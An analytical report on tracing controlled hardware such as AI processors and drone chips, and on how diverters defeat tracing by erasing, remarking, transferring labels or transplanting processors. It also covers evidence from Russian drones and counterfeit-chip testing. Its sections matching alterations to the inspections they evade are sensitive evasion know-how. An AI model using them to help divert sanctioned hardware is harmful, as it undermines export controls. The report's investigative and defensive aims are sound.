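# Erasing, relabelling and rebuilding hardware to defeat tracing

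## How hardware is traced and where the trace can be broken

Hardware tracing means finding out how a manufactured item got from its maker to the place where it was found. Police have long traced guns. Investigators now trace electronics too, because governments forbid certain hardware sales, such as sales of chips to Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons makers and of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) processors to buyers in China. Some of the hardware reaches these buyers anyway. A diverter is a person or firm that moves controlled hardware to a forbidden user and hides the transfer.

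A trace is a chain of records that runs from an identifier to the item's maker and then to each known buyer. An identifier is any mark, number, key or physical trait that ties an item to a maker, a batch or a single unit. Grinding the marking off a chip, putting a false label on a server and moving a processor to a new circuit board are all attacks on the identifier.

### The steps of a trace

Gun tracing in the United States is about as simple as tracing gets. According to NSSF, the US firearms industry's trade association, the federal firearms bureau (ATF) gives the serial number to the manufacturer or importer and asks who bought the gun. If the buyer was a distributor, ATF asks the distributor the same question, and continues down the commercial chain until it reaches a retail dealer. Small Arms Survey (2009) divides tracing into two steps, which are identifying the weapon uniquely from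 its markings and physical characteristics and then following its changes of ownership through documents. Investigators aim to find the point at which a legal item entered the illicit market, but they often fail.

Investigators who trace electronic parts ask the same questions, usually without police powers. The best-known work for Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a UK-based organisation. They photograph the markings on weapons recovered in war zones and send "trace requests" to manufacturers and intermediaries. They need the object or very good pictures of it. CAR explains in *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022) that it does not base investigations on social media images, partly because these often don't show the external and internal markings that a trace requires.

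*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a report written with CAR, traces one supply chain almost from end to end. In 2024 CAR's staff found two components from the same European company in the navigation units of North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine. The company had made one in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and had shipped each about a month later. Its records showed lawful exports, in several consignments, to a distributor in Hong Kong. The next reported customers were three wholesalers in China, one of which had taken part in China–North Korea trade shows since at least 2009. The wholesalers are the last known holders before the missile factory.

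No single firm had a record of that whole chain. GS1 (2017), the standards body behind retail barcodes, calls the usual arrangement "one step up, one step down". Each company records its direct supplier and direct customer, so a trace has to proceed one company at a time. A manufacturer typically does not know the route an individual unit took. One missing company is enough to stop a trace, as the chip maker Marvell found when it tried to trace a chip recovered from a Russian surveillance drone in 2016. According to The Japan Times (2022), Marvell had shipped the part, which cost less than $2, to an Asian distributor in 2009. The distributor sold it to a broker that later went out of business, and Marvell could not trace it further.

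According to Small Arms Survey, a successful trace depends on marking, record-keeping and cooperation. Records and cooperation often fail. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* reports 3,087 trace requests between 2015 and 2019 and 1,238 responses, a rate of 40 per cent. In 30 per cent of attempted traces, the holder had destroyed or discarded the records, or said that they had expired or no longer existed. These figures are a poor guide to how often chip makers will answer, because about five in eight of the requests went to governments and many concerned weapons and ammunition. Defense One (2024) quotes a US Senate report that described the replies of the chip makers Intel, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices to trace requests about Russian weapons as "delayed, nonresponsive, or nonexistent".

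Marking can fail even where the other two conditions hold. AMD, another American chip maker, told a Senate subcommittee that it had received "dozens and dozens" of trace requests. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), it had answered all of them except those where someone had covered or scratched out the chip's identifying information. AMD was describing its own conduct, but the exception is believable, because a maker that has good records and is willing to search them still needs an identifier to look up.

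### What an identifier can prove

Spleeters (2024), who works for CAR, told the US Senate that recovered items usually bear lot, batch or serial numbers. An investigator can trace an item much further with some of these numbers than with others. GS1 distinguishes three levels of identification, which for hardware amount to type, batch and unit.

A type identifier, such as a part number, shows which model an item is. That may be all a customs officer needs, because export rules apply to some models and not to others. It is weak evidence for a trace, though, because it leads to every customer who ever bought that model. According to DW, the German chip maker Infineon says it produces around 30 billion chips a year and can hardly control how buyers resell them.

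A batch identifier, such as a date code or lot code, links an item to others the factory made at about the same time. If the whole batch went to one customer, the identifier can be nearly as useful for tracing as a serial number. Hayes describes how CAR, with the manufacturer's help, traced a Japanese component from an Iranian-designed drone to a production batch sent in 2017 to a single company in Hong Kong. But if the manufacturer split a batch among five distributors, the investigator has five leads to follow.

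A production date also sets the earliest time at which a part could have been diverted. CAR found a voltage converter made between 9 and 15 January 2023 in a drone that Ukrainian forces recovered on 22 April, so production, sale, assembly and use together took less than fifteen weeks. A date can also show whether a part was made before the rule against selling it, but it does not identify the seller. In January 2024, German customs told the arms group Rheinmetall that civilian fuel pumps made in July 2020 had reached Russia. According to DW, Rheinmetall replied that the delivery was not its own.

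Only a unit identifier, usually a serial number, singles out one object. A secret key inside a chip can also serve as one. The checker has the device sign a fresh challenge with the key, without ever reading the key itself, in a check called attestation. GS1 points out that a serialised object can exist in only one place at a time, so it takes a single unambiguous path through the supply chain. If two objects carry the same serial number and the maker did not issue it twice, at least one of the labels is false.

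Many cheap parts have no unit identifier. A European relay manufacturer told CAR that the mass production of components without serial numbers was one reason it could not control where its products went. Tracing by serial number also depends on the maker's records. If they show only which lots were sold to whom, the maker can trace a part only by its lot.

### An AI processor in a server, from the outside in

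An AI processor begins as a die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. The manufacturer encloses one or more dies in a package, a housing with contacts on it, and puts a top marking on the outside that gives the maker's name, a part number and a date or lot code. A factory solders the package to a printed circuit board and fits a cooler over it. The board goes into a server chassis, which is shipped in a carton with accompanying papers. Each stage adds identifiers, and the further inside the hardware an identifier is, the more access it takes to read.

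| Identifier | What it ties the item to | Who can read it | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping papers | Type and quantity, sometimes units | Customs officers, carriers, buyer and seller | Access to the documents |
| Carton label | Type, often a unit | Anyone who handles the box | Eyes or a barcode scanner |
| Chassis sticker | One server | Anyone standing at the server | Eyes or a barcode scanner |
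| Printed board serial number | One board | Someone who has opened the server | Hand tools, then eyes or a barcode scanner |
| Top marking | Type and batch | Someone who has also taken off the cooler | Tools, good light, perhaps a magnifier |
| Number reported by firmware | One board or one processor | An administrator of the server | A powered machine and suitable software |
| Fused identifier | One die | Someone with access to the chip's internal data, possibly only the maker | A powered chip and software with the right permissions |

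Firmware is software stored on a device that starts the device and reports what it is. A fused identifier is a number that the manufacturer writes permanently into the die.

For the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI work, the middle rows of the table overlap. NVIDIA (2023) explains in a customer guide that each of its GPUs carries a visible serial number sticker with a barcode. An administrator can also get the serial number without opening the server, by running the command nvidia-smi or querying the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that many servers contain for remote maintenance. Some servers lack this controller, and some controllers cannot list a GPU's serial number. Where a newer interface called Redfish is available, a single query can return a part number, a production date and a serial number, which provide information at each of the three levels.

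An inspector can read a GPU board's serial number from the board itself or through software, and the two should match, according to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi. A mismatch is a reason to look harder. A match shows that the two records of the board's identity are consistent, but not that the processor soldered to the board is the original one, because the serial number belongs to the board or module, according to NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_serial*. The board's part number is likewise stored in the InfoROM, a small store of persistent data on the GPU board, according to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*.

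Other numbers identify the processor. The nvidia-smi manual lists a UUID, a globally unique code for the GPU that does not match any physical label, and a 64-bit "Per Device Identifier". An investigator cannot read either one unless the card has power, and neither helps in a trace unless the maker kept a record linking it to a sale. NVIDIA calls the UUID and the serial number "immutable", but this is the manufacturer's description, not a test result, and NVIDIA does not specify in its definitions which of these numbers, if any, are fused into the die. On some machines, nvidia-smi can also report the serial number of the chassis, which links the processor to the sticker on the outside of the box.

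Customs officers can stop a shipment, but they normally see only the paper and stickers at the top of the table. Only the people who run the server have routine access to the entries at the bottom, and in a diversion case they may be working for the diverter.

### Four ways to alter an identifier

Defacement means removing a marking without replacing it. It leaves a blank or a scar, so anyone who looks closely can tell that something is missing. A defaced item can sometimes still be traced. For example, ATF's National Tracing Center runs a programme to identify guns with destroyed or altered serial numbers.

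Relabelling means replacing a genuine label or top marking with a false one. The trade also calls this remarking when it is done to a chip. An investigator who trusts the false marking may ask the wrong manufacturer, or ask the right one about a product it never made, and an officer who trusts it may see no reason to investigate at all.

Label transfer means moving a genuine label from one item to another. Checking the number against a database cannot expose the transfer, because the number matches the maker's records and the lookup returns the true history of the item the label came from.

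In a board transplant, someone removes a processor from its original board and solders it to a different one. This separates the processor from the original board's sticker, serial number and stored data without any forgery. People may also do this for reasons unrelated to tracing, such as repair, so a transplanted processor is not by itself evidence of diversion.

### What a diverter wants to hide

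Which alteration makes sense depends on who is going to look, and when.

At a border, the diverter needs to hide what the item is. A forbidden processor has to pass for a permitted one, or for something other than a processor, so the type identifiers on the papers, the carton and the product have to match the false description. Relabelling suits this better than defacement, because a blank patch attracts suspicion.

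When an item is found in a weapon or a seized server, investigators can often tell its type from the design, which leaves only the identity of the particular unit to hide. The diverter hides it to protect the supplier, who may want to sell again. The date code, lot code and serial number are the marks that could expose the supplier. Defacing them is enough, because a blank patch does the diverter little harm once investigators already have the item.

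Hiding that an item has moved is a different problem, because an auditor may visit the recorded owner and compare the serial numbers on the racks with the invoices, or with a registry (a database linking each unit's identifier to its recorded owner and location). The correct identifiers must still be present and legible after the hardware has gone, so grinding them off would alert the auditor. Transferring the labels to other hardware works as long as the auditor checks only the labels.

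One alteration can serve several of these aims. Putting a false top marking on a controlled chip to pass it off as an ordinary one may also remove the lot code.

### Tamper-resistant and tamper-evident

Makers can protect an identifier in two ways that are easy to confuse. A tamper-resistant identifier is hard to alter, while a tamper-evident one may be easy to alter but shows when it has been. An ordinary paper sticker is neither. A sticker that breaks into fragments when peeled is tamper-evident, but it is easy to remove with a fingernail. A number fused into a die is tamper-resistant, but if someone found a way to change the number the chip reports, the change might not be visible from the outside.

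Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the item and knows what an intact one looks like. It also does not recover an erased number. AMD could not trace the scratched chips, although they had clearly been tampered with, because it had no number to search for.

A tamper-resistant identifier can still be separated from the hardware it identifies. Even if a serial number stored on a board were impossible to rewrite, it would stay with the board when someone removed the processor.

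## Chip markings removed from drones used against Ukraine

Forensic examiners in Kyiv have found chips with erased markings in two types of drone that Russia uses against Ukraine, the Shahed-136 and the Supercam S350. The Shahed-136, which Russia uses to attack Ukrainian cities, is an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russian factories now build their own version, the Geran-2. The Supercam S350 is a reconnaissance drone made by the Russian company Unmanned Systems Group. It may contain dozens of foreign-made parts, according to Meduza's *Eye in the sky* (2025).

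### What the Kyiv institute found

*Mechanical and laser erasure*, Podkidyshev's article for the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports a Telegram announcement by Oleksandr Ruvin, who directs the Kyiv Scientific Research Institute of Forensic Expertise. The institute examines the wreckage of Russian weapons. Ruvin said that markings on chips in the navigation and control systems of Shahed-136 samples had been erased mechanically. In the Supercam S350, chip markings had been erased with a laser, which he called a more complicated method. He added that mechanical erasure removes part or all of a marking. Partial erasure can remove the maker's name but leave the date code readable, or the reverse.

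Ruvin also described one reconnaissance drone, possibly the same Supercam, in more detail. According to Podolyak, in *Chips were found in a Russian reconnaissance drone with laser-erasable markings*, the erased chips were in the unit that captures, processes and transmits video, where only "some single components" had lost their markings.

Both statements probably date from the winter of 2023–24. Podkidyshev's article links to a story dated 15 December 2023, and Podolyak's to one dated 5 January 2024. UNN's *The enemy has begun to equip its drones attacking Ukraine*, which repeats Ruvin's explanation, is time-stamped 29 January 2024. None of the three articles gives the number of drones the institute examined, the number of erased chips or the dates the drones came down.

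It is also unclear who erased the markings. Ruvin blames the Russians, but Iran built the first Shaheds that Russia fired at Ukraine. Hayes notes that investigators from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sometimes cannot tell from the wreckage whether a drone came from an Iranian or a Russian factory. An Iranian workshop could have ground the markings off the chips before Russia bought the drone.

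### How common removal is

No one appears to have published the share of parts whose markings were removed. The nearest substitute is CAR's record of the parts it has documented in Ukraine, which numbered well over 12,000 by 2025. Hayes writes that most of the missile and drone parts carry the marks of major American, Asian or European brands, so removal must be the exception. He also gives figures for the parts that investigators could not trace to a maker or a country.

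| Sample | Parts | Parts of unknown maker or origin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Shahed-136-pattern drones, 2022–24 | Nearly 2,000 | Fewer than 600 (under 30%) |
| Russian drones, February 2022 to April 2025 | Share of a joint sample of 3,211 | 24.9% |
| Russian missiles, same period | Share of the same joint sample | 11.2% |
| Voltage converters in one Kh-69 cruise missile, August 2024 | 71 | 11 (about 15%) |

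These shares are upper limits on how often someone concealed a part's maker by removing the maker's name. The true figures are probably much lower, because fire and impact also destroy markings, and many small parts, such as capacitors, never had a maker's name on them. But the shares don't count parts that kept the maker's name and lost their date or lot code, and these may be just as hard to trace.

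The unknown share is more than twice as high in Russian drones as in Russian missiles. Erased markings might explain some of that gap, but so might cheaper and more obscure parts in the drones, and the published data are not detailed enough to separate the two explanations. The summaries of Conflict Armament Research's first thirteen Ukraine dispatches (May 2022 to February 2024) cover production dates, makers and shared sets of components, but don't mention erased markings. This is only weak evidence that removal is uncommon, because each summary is just a few sentences long.

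### What investigators read from the other parts

A blank chip is a less serious obstacle to tracing a weapon because the weapon usually contains many other parts. In The Record's *Ukraine's drone whisperers*, Damien Spleeters of CAR describes how a team unscrews a weapon piece by piece and photographs every part until the markings are readable. A full weapon can have hundreds of parts. The maker of a chip can usually use its date code to identify the distributors that received the parts. Spleeters's team repeats this process for many parts and looks for names that recur.

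Hayes reports that traces across hundreds of component supply chains led to just a handful of large distributors. So if someone erases the markings on one chip but not on the chip next to it, the marked chip may well lead to the same distributor. This works less well for an unusual part that came through a separate channel.

Identical designs also help investigators identify blank chips. Spleeters says that four models of Russian missile use the same satellite navigation module, built from the same set of parts by the same manufacturers. Hayes identifies the module as the SN-99 and its producer as the Russian company KB Navis. An investigator who finds a blank chip in one copy of such a module can look at the same spot on another copy. That would give the blank chip's part number but not its lot code, since the two chips may come from different lots.

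A weapon's design can show which country made it. In August 2023, Conflict Armament Research concluded from the design and key parts of two Geran-2 drones that Russia had started to build its own version of the Shahed. *A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (Sue, Brewer and Oliemans, 2026) describes how three members of the United Nations panel on North Korea travelled to Kyiv in April 2024 to inspect a missile that had hit Kharkiv. They matched its eight connection yokes, and its rings of 20 and 45 bolts, to footage of a missile factory on North Korean state television. The housings of its steering gear were trapezoidal, whereas those on the most similar Russian missile, the Iskander-M, are rounded. A few small marks had also survived, including a handwritten Korean character on a barometer and the number 1120901, which probably means 1 September 2023 in the North Korean calendar.

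UN experts on Yemen have also relied on surviving marks. The UN Panel of Experts (2022) found that two cargoes of weapons seized from dhows by the US Navy in 2021 had markings and technical features consistent with those of weapons from earlier seizures. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) examined anti-tank missiles captured inside Yemen that still bore 2017 manufacturing dates, so they had not come from old stocks.

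In 2026, examiners could still date some parts in Russian drones from their markings. Daly (2026), in *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones*, reports on a Ukrainian forensic analysis of a Geran-2 that hit the city of Ivano-Frankivsk on 24 March 2026. The examiners dated an Infineon communication chip to May 2025, an STMicroelectronics microcontroller to July 2025 and an Analog Devices chip to November 2025, about four months before the strike. Daly also writes that someone had deliberately damaged many of the markings, and that the examiners could identify several parts only by forensic reconstruction. She does not say which parts these were, so some of the dates may come from reconstructed markings.

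Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions policy, has described other drones that Ukraine shot down in March 2026. According to Korabelov.info's *Russian drones with "fresh" circuit boards* (2026), they contained American parts from late 2025 and circuit boards printed in March 2026. Vlasiuk said Ukraine had given manufacturers dozens, and possibly hundreds, of serial numbers that year so they could investigate their own sales. Some of these may be lot codes rather than serial numbers.

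Erasure can still distort what investigators conclude from the parts they identify. Vlasiuk noted that the Shahed-type drones contained no parts from the Dutch chip maker NXP for the first time in a long while, and he took this as a sign that pressure on supply channels was working. He may be right, but the list of identified brands would look the same if someone had ground the markings off NXP chips. Anyone who uses such lists to measure the effect of sanctions also needs to know how many chips had no markings.

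### Markings that name the wrong maker

A legible marking can also be false. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Are Assembled Almost Entirely From Foreign-Made Parts* summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists that identified hundreds of parts in the drones. The journalists sent photographs to European manufacturers, and two, REMA Group and Diotec Semiconductor, replied that the pictured parts were not their products.

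A reply like this is only weak evidence of counterfeiting by itself. The journalists might have misread a logo, or the company might have misjudged a photograph. Companies also have a reason to deny that a part found in a drone is theirs, since an admission could hurt them badly and a denial would not.

Hayes writes that some of the parts CAR documented are counterfeit and that CAR confirmed this with the manufacturers whose brands they bear. The UN experts found bearings in the North Korean missile with the markings of a high-quality manufacturer. Sue and colleagues report that the manufacturer attributed them to an unrelated producer in another jurisdiction, which is more informative than a plain denial. The same missile contained capacitors labelled "Rnboycan". The Japanese manufacturer Rubycon warns on its website that products with that name are not its own.

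Vlasiuk estimates in The Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* (2026) that around 30 per cent of the Western-branded chips in Russian weapons could be counterfeit or made in unauthorised extra production at genuine factories in Asia. The article does not explain how he reached this figure, so it is best treated as an informed guess. If it is roughly right, a large minority of the readable markings in these weapons are of little use for tracing, and nobody needs to erase them to protect a supplier. Markings on counterfeits lead investigators to the wrong company, while those on unauthorised extra chips lead to the right company, which has no record of selling the chips.

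### Why metal often keeps an erased number and plastic doesn't

Forensic laboratories can often restore a serial number that someone has ground off a gun or a car. Stamping a digit into steel also deforms the metal beneath the visible groove. Grinding the surface flat removes the groove but can leave some of the deformed metal in place. If an examiner then applies a suitable acid, or an electric current through a solution, the deformed metal corrodes at a slightly different rate from the surrounding metal and the digit becomes visible again.

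*Modulating Reaction Kinetics Using an Electrolytic Method* tests an electrical version of this technique on vehicle identification numbers in a common structural steel. The numbers reappeared within three to four minutes, more than five times as fast as with conventional techniques. The method relies on a difference of at most 6 millivolts between the corrosion potentials of the deformed and intact metal. Corrosion potential is roughly a measure of how readily a metal dissolves. An additive in the solution improved the contrast by forming a protective film that kept the intact metal smoother while the current etched the characters. The researchers have yet to adapt the method to corrosion-resistant alloys, and it cannot work if the grinder went below the deformed layer.

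The marking on top of a chip is harder to recover. Most chips have a moulded plastic housing, and the factory prints the marking in ink or burns it into the surface with a laser. Neither process presses on the material below, and plastic has no metal crystal structure that could hold the shape of a letter as a pattern of strain. Once someone has removed the thin marked layer, there is usually no trace of the marking underneath.

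Even so, the examiners in the Ivano-Frankivsk case identified several parts by reconstruction. Daly does not describe their method. Some erasures may have been incomplete, leaving the edge of a logo or half a line of text faintly visible. Examiners can also open or image a package to identify the die inside, but this normally reveals the type of chip, not its batch.

A light pass with a laser or grinder may permanently remove the lot code from a plastic chip, but someone erasing a number stamped into an engine block or steel bearing has to cut deep to be sure it can't be recovered.

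### Why so many markings are left alone

Volume must partly explain why Russia's drones are full of readable chips even though erasing the markings is so effective. CAR's sample averages about 100 documented parts per Shahed-pattern drone. According to The Kyiv Independent, Russia produced nearly 3,000 Shahed-type drones a month in 2025. Erasing every marking would therefore mean treating around 300,000 parts a month, counting only the kinds of part that survive a crash. Workers would also have to do it after assembly and testing, or find some other way to tell the parts apart, and careless grinding can ruin a working board.

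The benefit is also small. Defacement protects the supplier, but many of Russia's suppliers don't seem to need protection. UNITED24 Media cites trade data showing that 178 companies, most of them registered in China or Hong Kong, made at least 672 shipments of restricted European-produced components to Russia between January 2024 and March 2025. If a trace exposes one of these companies, Russian buyers can turn to many others. The Kyiv Independent found a Moscow trader, Niokr-Trade, openly advertising an "unlimited assortment" of imported components on its website, which suggests that it is unlikely to ask its customers to grind the markings off chips.

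Hayes reports that most of these intermediaries have no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities, and he describes local distributors and online retailers that operate for profit. They may not know or care that a chip will end up in a drone, and a trace that identifies them months later comes too late to stop the sale.

However, a distributor that buys directly from a Western manufacturer can lose its account if the manufacturer matches a lot code to its orders. That is presumably why Ukraine passes the numbers on. Such a distributor would have a good reason to want the markings removed from its own parts, but would not care about the rest of the board.

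### What selective erasure reveals

Ruvin instead concludes that the chips with erased markings are critical to Russia, strategically important and irreplaceable, because someone had erased the markings on only a certain group of chips. If he is right, sanctions officials could use the blank chips to identify which parts to concentrate on.

His argument has a gap, because an examiner can't know that a chip is irreplaceable without knowing what the chip is. If the institute identified the erased chips by other means, their part numbers would be much better evidence of scarcity than the erasure, but the UNN articles don't include them. If it did not identify the chips, it cannot know that Russia has no substitute. UNN also reports that the institute's experts told a French television channel that anyone can buy some of the foreign parts in Russian drones online, but it doesn't say whether the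 erased chips are among them.

Other important chips have kept their markings. The STMicroelectronics microcontrollers that Daly lists process altitude, speed and navigation data. Ukrainian examiners identified them in the March 2026 drone and in one recovered in February 2025. In January 2026 Ukraine shot down two Geran-5s, a new jet-powered drone. One was intact enough to examine, and its satellite navigation receiver contained chips with the names of three American companies, according to The Kyiv Independent. Navigation is one of the two systems in which Ruvin's institute found erased chips in the Shahed-136. It would be strange to leave these markings if the aim were to hide the parts Russia most needs.

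Western governments and Japan keep a list of goods that Russia's arms industry needs. Its top tier covers integrated circuits that Russia can hardly produce and that few other countries make. Hayes reports that more than 25 per cent of the parts in CAR's Shahed sample fall into this tier, or roughly 25 per drone. Parts of unknown maker make up a slightly larger share of the sample, so based on CAR's totals alone, they could include all of the top-tier chips. The named examples from 2025 and 2026 make this unlikely for recent drones, but those examples come from a handful of wrecks.

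Traceability may explain the choice of which chips to erase better than scarcity does. A part number narrows the search for the buyer more when the chip has fewer customers, and a specialised video chip may have only twenty, compared with thousands for a common microcontroller. Ruvin called the erased parts in the reconnaissance drone "unique", and a unique part is both hard to replace and easy to trace. Someone who wanted only to protect a supplier would erase many of the same chips as someone who wanted to hide a military dependence.

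The erasure may also have nothing to do with sanctions. Electronics companies have long removed chip markings to make their products harder to copy, since part numbers help competitors work out a design. Russian engineers know the problem well. *Контрреинжиниринг радиоэлектронных средств* ("Counter-engineering of radio-electronic equipment"; Kostin, Vorunichev and Korzh, 2019) describes methods of reverse-engineering multilayer circuit boards and packaged chips, and ways to counter it. The Supercam's maker could plausibly want this protection from competitors, since its website presents the drone as a civilian product, according to Meduza. The erased chips in the reconnaissance drone were in the video unit, which might well contain design work worth protecting.

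The supplier of the video unit, rather than the drone's maker, may have erased the chip markings. Manufacturers can buy such units complete, and a supplier may erase the markings in every unit it sells, whoever the customer is. The markings were ground off in the Shahed and removed with a laser in the Supercam, which looks more like the separate habits of two workshops than a single policy from Moscow. This is only suggestive, because a single policy could leave each factory to use the tools it had.

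Drones used in Sudan show a different pattern that is easier to interpret. Armament Research Services' *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan* describes drones that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, have used since April 2024. A person who inspected one of them told Human Rights Watch that it had no markings and that someone had apparently scratched the serial numbers off its components on purpose. Los Angeles Times reporter Nabih Bulos examined at least two remnants of a related model and reported that all their serial numbers were gone.

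Removing every serial number, rather than only those on scarce parts, mainly protects whoever supplied the drone. It did not hide what the drones were, since Armament Research Services still assigns them to two models, the TMID-0013 and the TMID-0014, and describes them as Emirati.

More detail from the same Shahed and Supercam wreckage could narrow down the explanations. If the chip erased in one drone is legible in another of the same model, scarcity is a poor explanation. If it is blank in every copy, including those sold to civilian customers, it becomes more likely that someone erased the marking to protect a design. Scratches or burns that run from the chip onto the solder or a neighbouring part would show that the marking was erased after assembly, which would rule out the dealer who sold the chip.

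## Remarked chips in the counterfeit parts trade

Investigators know far more about false markings on chips than about the erased markings in drones, mainly because buyers who have paid for falsely marked chips send suspect parts to laboratories, and some of the results are public. A buyer who learns that a "new" chip is ten years old wants a refund, and an aircraft maker wants to know how many more of them it has installed.

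Counterfeiters put new top markings on used or lower-grade chips and sell them as new or better ones. The US Defense Department and its contractors count these chips as counterfeits, along with outright copies, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a 2011 hearing. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, told the hearing that much of the raw material was electronic waste shipped to China. Workers there took chips off old circuit boards, removed the markings, sometimes recoated the surface to hide the damage, and printed new markings.

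Remarking a chip destroys its original part number, date code and lot code. It doesn't change the die, and it usually leaves the package the same size. Laboratories look for contradictions between the new marking and the features that survive.

Counterfeiters remark cheap chips to look like expensive ones. Most of the tests that expose this false marking will also expose a forbidden chip that a diverter has remarked to look ordinary at a border.

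### The Senate inquiry and GAO's test purchases

The two best-known investigations of the trade are American and more than ten years old. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) identified about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the US military supply chain, involving more than a million parts and more than 650 suppliers.

Committee staff had asked a number of large defence contractors, and some of their testing companies, which suspect parts they had found over two years. Levin called these firms "just a slice" of the industry. The total therefore covers only suspect parts that these firms had caught, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many parts they bought. The total does show how patchy official reporting was, since companies and agencies filed only 271 reports in 2009 and 2010 with GIDEP, the Defense Department's exchange for warnings about bad parts.

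The staff then picked about 100 cases and traced them back through the supply chain. More than 70 per cent led to China, but the selected cases may not resemble the rest of the trade.

Senate Armed Services Committee staff could not rely on the chip markings for these traces. In one case, suspect transistors had reached the night-vision system of a Navy helicopter. They carried Fairchild Semiconductor's name, but the company told the committee it believed they were not its devices, so a trace that started from the name would have stopped there. The staff instead started from the buyer and followed the sales backwards, from a subcontractor in Texas to an electronics recycler, a company in Massachusetts, another in California, a distributor in the UK and finally Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen. According to the committee's record, the recycler had received the transistors in 72 pounds of surplus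 stock sent as scrap, and sold them as new because the packaging looked original.

At about the same time, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a fictitious company, joined two online trading platforms and ordered 16 military-grade parts. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that none of the 16 was legitimate. An independent laboratory, SMT Corp., tested 12 and called them all "suspect counterfeit", the strongest term it uses. GAO didn't have the other four tested, because it had ordered them under part numbers that no manufacturer had used.

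GAO warns that its sample cannot show how common counterfeits are, so this result is not a counterfeiting rate of 100 per cent. Four of the orders were for invented part numbers, and another five were for real parts with date codes later than the end of production. An honest seller would have had to refuse all nine. The remaining seven were for obsolete or rare parts, which GAO wanted new and in their original packaging. For each order, GAO bought from the first of the cheapest vendors to provide enough information for a purchase. All 13 vendors it used were in China, although 62 of the 396 that had answered its requests were in other countries. The purchases do show that some vendors care little about what they are asked for, since one offered to supply a part number that GAO had invented.

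### Recent counts

The latest figures come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics industry. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counts 748 reported parts in 2025, down 29.1 per cent from 1,055 the year before. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* gives that earlier total as the highest since 2015, but it included a single batch of 248 parts from the US government. Without that batch, the fall is 7.4 per cent.

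About 69 per cent of the parts reported in 2025, or roughly 515, were suspected counterfeits. The rest failed to meet their specifications in some other way. About 60 per cent of all reported parts were obsolete, which fits GAO's choice of which parts to order, but 36 per cent were still in production, so a buyer could have got them from an authorised dealer.

These numbers measure reporting at least as much as counterfeiting. Independent distributors and test laboratories filed about 80 per cent of the 2025 reports, and component makers only 4 per cent. A company that doesn't test its parts has nothing to report. ERAI's 748 can't be compared with the Senate's million, because an ERAI entry seems to cover a part number or a batch, not a single chip. An older Commerce Department survey, which Levin cited, counted incidents. The 387 companies and organisations that answered it reported 3,868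 in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008. Because the three sources count different things, their figures can't be combined to show a trend.

### What each laboratory test can show

The Senate Armed Services Committee found wide differences in how defence suppliers tested parts. Some used aggressive solvents or opened samples to look at the die, while others only checked that the parts worked. Laboratories can now follow AS6171, a standard for detecting counterfeit parts from the engineering body SAE. According to the University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026), SAE has an online tool for choosing which AS6171 tests to run, and the standard has had updates in 2026. These tests are meant to establish whether a part matches its marking, not who sold it.

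One laboratory ran much the same tests on all twelve of GAO's purchases, which allows a rare comparison of the tests. The table lists them roughly in order of cost and damage. The last column shows how many purchases failed each test, out of those the laboratory could use it on.

| Test | What it can reveal | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Alteration | 12 of 12 |
| Package measurements | Wrong type of package | 1 of 12 |
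| Ordinary solvents and scraping | Alteration | 4 of 6 |
| Stronger solvent for epoxy coatings | Alteration, occasionally the old marking | 3 of 4 |
| Solderability | Contacts in poor condition | 1 of 12 |
| X-ray fluorescence | Contacts made of the wrong metals | 6 of 12 |
| X-ray imaging | Wrong or mixed dies | 3 of 12 |
| Scanning electron microscope | Alteration | 10 of 12 |
| Opening the package | Maker, type and revision of the die | 9 of 12 |

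These figures are not error rates, because the laboratory used the same tests to judge whether a purchase was suspect. GAO also included no parts known to be genuine, so the results don't measure how often a test wrongly flags a genuine chip.

The cheapest check is to compare a chip's date code with the dates when the manufacturer made the part, and it requires no laboratory. Two of the memory chips that GAO bought had date codes from 2006 and 2007, but the manufacturer had last shipped that part in 2003. The mismatch proves that the markings are false but does not show when the chips were made.

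Visual inspection caught every purchase. Inspectors saw tops and bottoms of different colours, scratches, badly formed logos and markings that varied within a supposedly single batch. But these were professionals examining parts they already had reason to doubt, and others have found counterfeits much harder to spot. Mehraban, Azmeen-ur-Rahman and Hu (2025), in *WIP*, describe counterfeit amplifier chips in student laboratory kits at Oklahoma State University. For four years, the teaching staff could not tell them from genuine chips by eye. The differences in the logos were obvious under a microscope, but an unfamiliar logo proves little because a manufacturer may use different logos on different products.

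Software does somewhat better than the teachers did. *FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.17 per cent accuracy for a system that several organisations can train together without sharing their images. It also cites an earlier system, trained on microscope images of genuine chips, that reached 83 per cent. These results come from research datasets, and the systems could be much less useful in practice than they sound. If 1 per cent of chips were fake and the 94.17 per cent system made errors equally often on fake and genuine ones, then in a shipment of 10,000 it would flag about 94 of the 100 fakes and about 577 of the 9,900 genuine chips. Only about one flagged chip in seven would be fake, so someone would still have to check the flagged chips another way.

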